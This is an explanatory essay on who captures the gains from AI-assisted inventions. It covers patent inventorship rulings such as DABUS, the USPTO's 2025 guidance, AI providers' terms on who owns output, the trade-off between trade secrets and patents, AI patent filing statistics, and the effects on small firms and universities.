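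Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed 1,478 American industrial laboratories in 1994 for *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). On average, the laboratories considered patents effective for 35 per cent of their new products, compared with 46 per cent for complementary manufacturing, 51 per cent for secrecy and 53 per cent for being first to market. The figure for patents was higher in drugs. The survey is old, but it shows that most industries did not rely mainly on patents even before AI made them harder to defend.

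### Splitting the gain from a catalyst

Suppose a design firm with no factories pays an AI provider $1 million and finds a catalyst that saves $20 on every tonne of methanol. On yearly production of 5 million tonnes, the saving is $100 million before the cost of testing.

If only a few plants have suitable reactors, older plants still supply the rest of the market and the price of methanol doesn't change. If many plants have them, competition forces those plants to pass on to buyers any saving they would otherwise keep. If the design is patented and few plants are suitable, we assume that the design firm and the plants split the saving equally, since neither gains anything without the other. If it is patented and many plants are suitable, the firm can charge almost the full saving of $20 a tonne.

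| Net yearly gain, $ million | AI provider's fee | Design firm | Plant owners | Methanol buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent, few suitable plants | 1 | 49 | 50 | 0 |
| Patent, many suitable plants | 1 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| No patent, few suitable plants | 1 | −1 | 100 | 0 |
| No patent, many suitable plants | 1 | −1 | 0 | 100 |

Bulk disclosures and a higher obviousness bar move inventions from the top two rows to the bottom two. The design firm then has no reason to start the research, but other companies may. A company that owns a tenth of the suitable plants would save $10 million a year, so it would pay $1 million to find the catalyst itself. If many plants could use the catalyst, a buyer of 2 per cent of the methanol would save $2 million and might fund the search too. Research can therefore continue without patents when discovery is cheap, though different firms do it.

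Expensive testing changes this. If it costs $50 million to prove that the catalyst works, the company with a tenth of the plants needs more than five years to recover its money, and the small buyer needs more than 25. Only companies that already own many plants would be likely to try, so weaker patents favour them when testing is expensive. In software, where a competitor may need little more than a computer, users are more likely to get the gain, unless one firm controls the customers or the data.

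### Only people can be inventors

A patent can pay the firm that ran the AI only if the firm can get one, and a patent application must name an inventor. Stephen Thaler tested this around the world with applications that named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. Courts in the United States, Germany, South Korea and Japan all held that an inventor must be a human being, and the EPO's appeal board required a person with legal capacity. The Japan Patent Office's study notes that the German court did let Thaler name a person and add that AI had generated the invention. (South Africa, which doesn't examine applications for novelty, granted a DABUS patent in 2021.)

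The Japanese application was for a food container and devices for attracting attention. In its judgment of 30 January 2025, the Intellectual Property High Court (2025) reasoned that the right to a patent arises only when a natural person makes an invention. The court did not examine whether DABUS had really made this one, because nobody disputed it. Thaler also argued that the invention belonged to him as the machine's owner, much as fruit belongs to the owner of a tree. According to *AI as an Inventor of Patents?* (Yabe, 2025), the court rejected this because DABUS was not a tangible thing that someone could own in the relevant sense. Owning the AI, or the computers it runs on, therefore doesn't give someone ownership of what it invents.

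Thaler warned that applicants would name a person who had not invented anything, and that nobody would have standing to challenge the resulting patents. The court accepted that the law had not anticipated these problems but left them to the legislature, along with the question of whether AI inventions should get the same rights as human ones.

Under American law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, issued in November 2025, requires that person to have had "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand". A general goal or research plan is not enough. The person must also have known every element of the claim clearly enough that putting the invention into practice required only ordinary skill. The same test applies when an AI tool supplies ideas. The guidance withdraws the 2024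 rules that had applied a test for joint human inventors to people working with AI.

Suppose a packaging engineer asks a model for a better bottle cap, and it proposes a strap and slit disc moulded as one piece. It is unclear whether the engineer, by recognising a good answer, counts as having conceived it. The patent office usually won't ask, because it presumes that the named inventors are the real ones. IPWatchdog reports that the office will question inventorship only if the application lists an AI system. A dispute is more likely to arise later, when a rival accused of infringement demands to see the prompts.

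The law firm Nixon Peabody expects such defences to become common, according to the Taiwanese outlet yam News (*AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰*, 2026). The firm warns that one claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent, citing *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* (2025). In that case, the patent owner had left out a human co-inventor, so a court might treat a claim with no human inventor differently. The firm advises recording a human contribution to every claim. A prompt that gives a model genetic data from particular patients and asks for genes meeting stated conditions is better evidence of such a contribution than a request for every possible cancer treatment.

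Atamewan (2026) argues in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* that investors should pay less for AI-assisted inventions to reflect this uncertainty. If a patent would otherwise be worth $10 million but has a 20 per cent chance of failing because no human conceived the invention, it is worth $8 million before accounting for other risks. A plant owner negotiating a licence can use the same doubt to bargain for a lower royalty.

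Inventorship could also give part of the patent to an outsider. Yabe reports that a Japanese government programme lists people who select training data, fine-tune a model, engineer prompts or review output as possible inventors. Experts interviewed for the Japan Patent Office's study warned that employees of a specialised AI developer might qualify when they work with a customer, and recommended settling the rights by contract. In the United States, each co-owner of a patent can normally license it without the others' consent and without sharing the income, so a developer that owned even a small share could license the customer's main rival.

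### What the providers' terms give the customer

The large model providers do not claim ownership of what their customers generate. Under OpenAI's business agreement, as between the two parties and as far as the law permits, the customer "owns all Output". The version on OpenAI's site dates from May 2025, and ConductAtlas, an archive of online contracts, recorded the same clause in August 2026 on its page *OpenAI Business Terms*. Under Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, which cover schools, a customer "owns its Outputs", and ConductAtlas quotes the same sentence from Anthropic's commercial terms. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) transfer to individual users the company's "right, title, and interest—if any—in Outputs".

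The words "if any" matter because a provider can transfer only the rights it has. If no human conceived the catalyst, the contract can't create a patent on it. The customer also has no contractual protection against someone else who gets the same answer. OpenAI warns that "Output may not be unique, and other users may receive similar content", and a response generated for another user belongs to that user.

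To protect their own market, OpenAI generally bars customers from using output to develop competing AI models, and Anthropic bars consumers from using its services to develop any competing product. These restrictions hardly affect a catalyst designer, but they could stop a chemistry company from using a general model's answers to train a competing AI research assistant.

Data owners can also keep a claim on the returns. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), information that ChatGPT retrieves from another company's application belongs to neither OpenAI nor the user, and that company's terms may govern it. A firm that owns a database of catalyst measurements could therefore charge for access and perhaps restrict what subscribers do with the results.

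Under the same terms, the developer promises to cover some customers if another company alleges that the output infringes its rights. But the promise excludes output that the customer has modified or combined with products from elsewhere, and nearly every physical invention involves both. A methanol plant therefore should not expect the developer to pay if a catalyst suggested by the model infringes a patent.

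### Why Japanese companies disagreed

In the Japanese study, researchers asked eleven organisations whether the law should protect inventions that AI makes autonomously. Four said yes and four said no. The researchers did not count an organisation as a yes if it merely accepted protection as unavoidable because nobody can tell which inventions are autonomous.

Drug makers that favoured patent protection feared that without it they could not recover the cost of turning a compound found by AI into a medicine. Opponents included the electronics or telecoms company mentioned earlier, which feared mass patenting by well-funded foreign AI developers.

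Both positions make sense for the companies' businesses. A drug typically depends on a few patents, and owning the trial programme doesn't protect it from generic copies. A phone contains thousands of patentable features, and its maker, which owns factories and distribution, has more to lose from other people's patents than from having none of its own. The even split among only eleven organisations doesn't show how Japanese industry as a whole would vote.

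Most of the legal experts in the study thought that the word "invention" in Japan's statute could already cover inventions made autonomously by AI, though nobody could patent them while inventors have to be human. Some advised against explicitly excluding these inventions, in case other countries begin to protect them.

### Keeping the invention secret

A firm that can't get a patent, or doesn't trust one, can try to keep its invention secret. This works better for processes, such as the bottle cap's moulding method, than for products that anyone can buy and cut open. American trade-secret law forbids theft and breach of confidence but allows competitors to take apart a product they have bought or make the same discovery independently.

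Secrecy also favours owners of complementary assets. A methanol company can keep its catalyst inside its own reactors, whereas the design firm has to sell the catalyst. The firm's contracts can forbid customers to analyse it, but each new customer increases the risk of a leak.

To compare a secret with a patent, suppose the invention earns v a year while only one firm has it. If the chance that rivals work it out is h a year and the interest rate is r, the secret is worth

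v / (r + h)

With v at $10 million and both rates at 10 per cent, the secret is worth $50 million. A twenty-year patent that was sure to be granted and upheld would be worth about $86 million. Assuming that a failed application reveals everything, the firm should therefore apply only if its chance of getting and keeping the patent exceeds about 58 per cent. If AI helps rivals and h rises to 50 per cent, the secret is worth only $17 million, and the firm should apply if that chance exceeds about 19 per cent.

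AI therefore has two opposite effects on the choice. A higher bar lowers the chance of getting a patent, which favours secrecy, while better tools for analysing products and repeating discoveries favour applying. Secrecy should remain attractive for processes that leave no trace in the product, particularly if they depend on private data. (The calculation leaves out the risk, discussed earlier, that a rival patents the same invention.)

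Firms can't count on keeping an invention secret first and patenting it later. Celanese had sold a sweetener made by a secret process for more than a year before it applied to patent the process. In *Celanese v. International Trade Commission* (2024), the Federal Circuit held that those sales barred the patent, even though they had not revealed the process.

An employee who pastes a secret recipe into a personal account with an outside AI model may also weaken the firm's claim that it took reasonable care to protect the secret. Anthropic's consumer terms allow it to train on a user's content unless the user opts out, and in some cases even if the user does. OpenAI's business agreement, by contrast, forbids OpenAI to train on a customer's content without permission.

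### Who files patents on AI

Patent counts show who seeks rights over AI technology. *IFI Insights* (2026), an annual review by the patent-data company IFI CLAIMS, reports that applicants worldwide filed 209,518 AI patent applications in 2025. Samsung filed the most, followed by Huawei and Google.

| Company | AI applications worldwide, 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 2,162 | 1.0% |
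| Huawei | 1,822 | 0.9% |
| Google | 1,672 | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0.02% |
| Anthropic | 8 | 0.004% |

The top three filers together accounted for less than 3 per cent of the total, so AI patenting is spread widely. IFI found no patents held by DeepSeek or xAI, and OpenAI has promised to use its patents only defensively. Leading model developers apparently expect to profit in other ways, such as keeping their models' weights secret and charging for access. So far, there is little evidence that AI developers will patent everything, although they might behave differently if the law let them patent whatever their models invented.

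Computing power is probably more concentrated. IFI cites an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will spend $741 billion in 2026, 75 per cent more than in 2025. This spending is not yet a return, but a competitor would find it much harder to match than a few thousand patent applications.

Rankings of AI patent owners depend heavily on the method. WIPO (2026), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, extended its count of generative AI patents to the end of 2025. *An Explosion of GenAI Patent Filings* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, reports that SoftBank came first in that count with nearly 3,000 patent families (groups of applications for the same invention in different countries), almost all published in 2025. That is more than Samsung's total for all kinds of AI in IFI's table, where SoftBank doesn't lead, so the two counts must define AI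 patents or their owners differently. A published family may also contain no granted patent.

Counts like IFI's mostly cover patents on AI, such as a new way to train a model or a self-driving system that uses AI. The Japan Patent Office's study distinguishes these from inventions that researchers developed with AI's help, such as a drug, and inventions that AI made autonomously. A drug company could find all its compounds with AI and not appear in the rankings. Nobody can reliably count inventions made with or by AI, because none of the six jurisdictions in the study requires applicants to disclose that they used it.

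Filing totals don't show a move to secrecy either. Neowin's *Here's what latest data says about Apple and Google patents* (2026) reports IFI's finding that American applications fell by 9 per cent in 2025. IFI's Lily Iacurci, quoted in Briefly's *IFI Report*, wondered whether companies were relying more on trade secrets or whether the fall was a lingering effect of COVID-19. But the patent office's figures, given earlier, show a 2 per cent rise in fiscal 2025. IFI may be counting applications by publication date, in which case the fall reflects earlier filing decisions.

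### Small firms

A small firm usually has an idea but no factory, so it must sell the idea or find a partner. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. A patent solves this problem because the firm can reveal the idea and still own it.

There is good evidence that patents help start-ups. In *What Is a Patent Worth?* (2020), Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist compared similar firms that did and didn't get their first patent, using the fact that some American examiners are stricter than others. Five years later, employment had grown 55 per cent more and sales 80 per cent more at the firms with a patent. A higher bar for patentability would take that advantage from some firms, but it would also free others from rivals' weak patents, an effect the comparison doesn't capture.

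AI lets small firms rent research tools that once required a large laboratory, but their competitors can rent the same tools. A small firm that wants to stay independent therefore needs an asset of its own, such as measurements that few others have, a close relationship with one group of customers, or a production method it can keep secret. Otherwise its best chance may be to sell itself early to a company with factories, at a price that depends largely on whether the small firm has a patent.

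### Universities

Universities rely even more than small firms do on patents to earn money from inventions. They rarely manufacture anything, and their researchers want to publish, which rules out secrecy. In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities own most inventions they make with federal research money. They usually license these inventions to companies.

Most universities earn little from licensing patents. Walter Valdivia found in *University Start-Ups* (2013) that eight universities received half of all American university licensing income in 2012 and that most licensing offices did not cover their costs. Weaker patents would therefore hurt a few universities with valuable drugs much more than the rest, whose research depends on grants and tuition fees. Some early discoveries might also go unused if no company would pay to develop them without an exclusive licence.

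A university that publishes a million predicted compounds can also create prior art against its own later patent applications, generally immediately in Europe and after a one-year grace period in the United States. Its more durable assets may be those a model can't generate, such as decades of patient records, collections of biological samples, and laboratories that can test predictions. The university can charge companies for access to these without a patent, if patients' consent and the conditions of its grants allow it.
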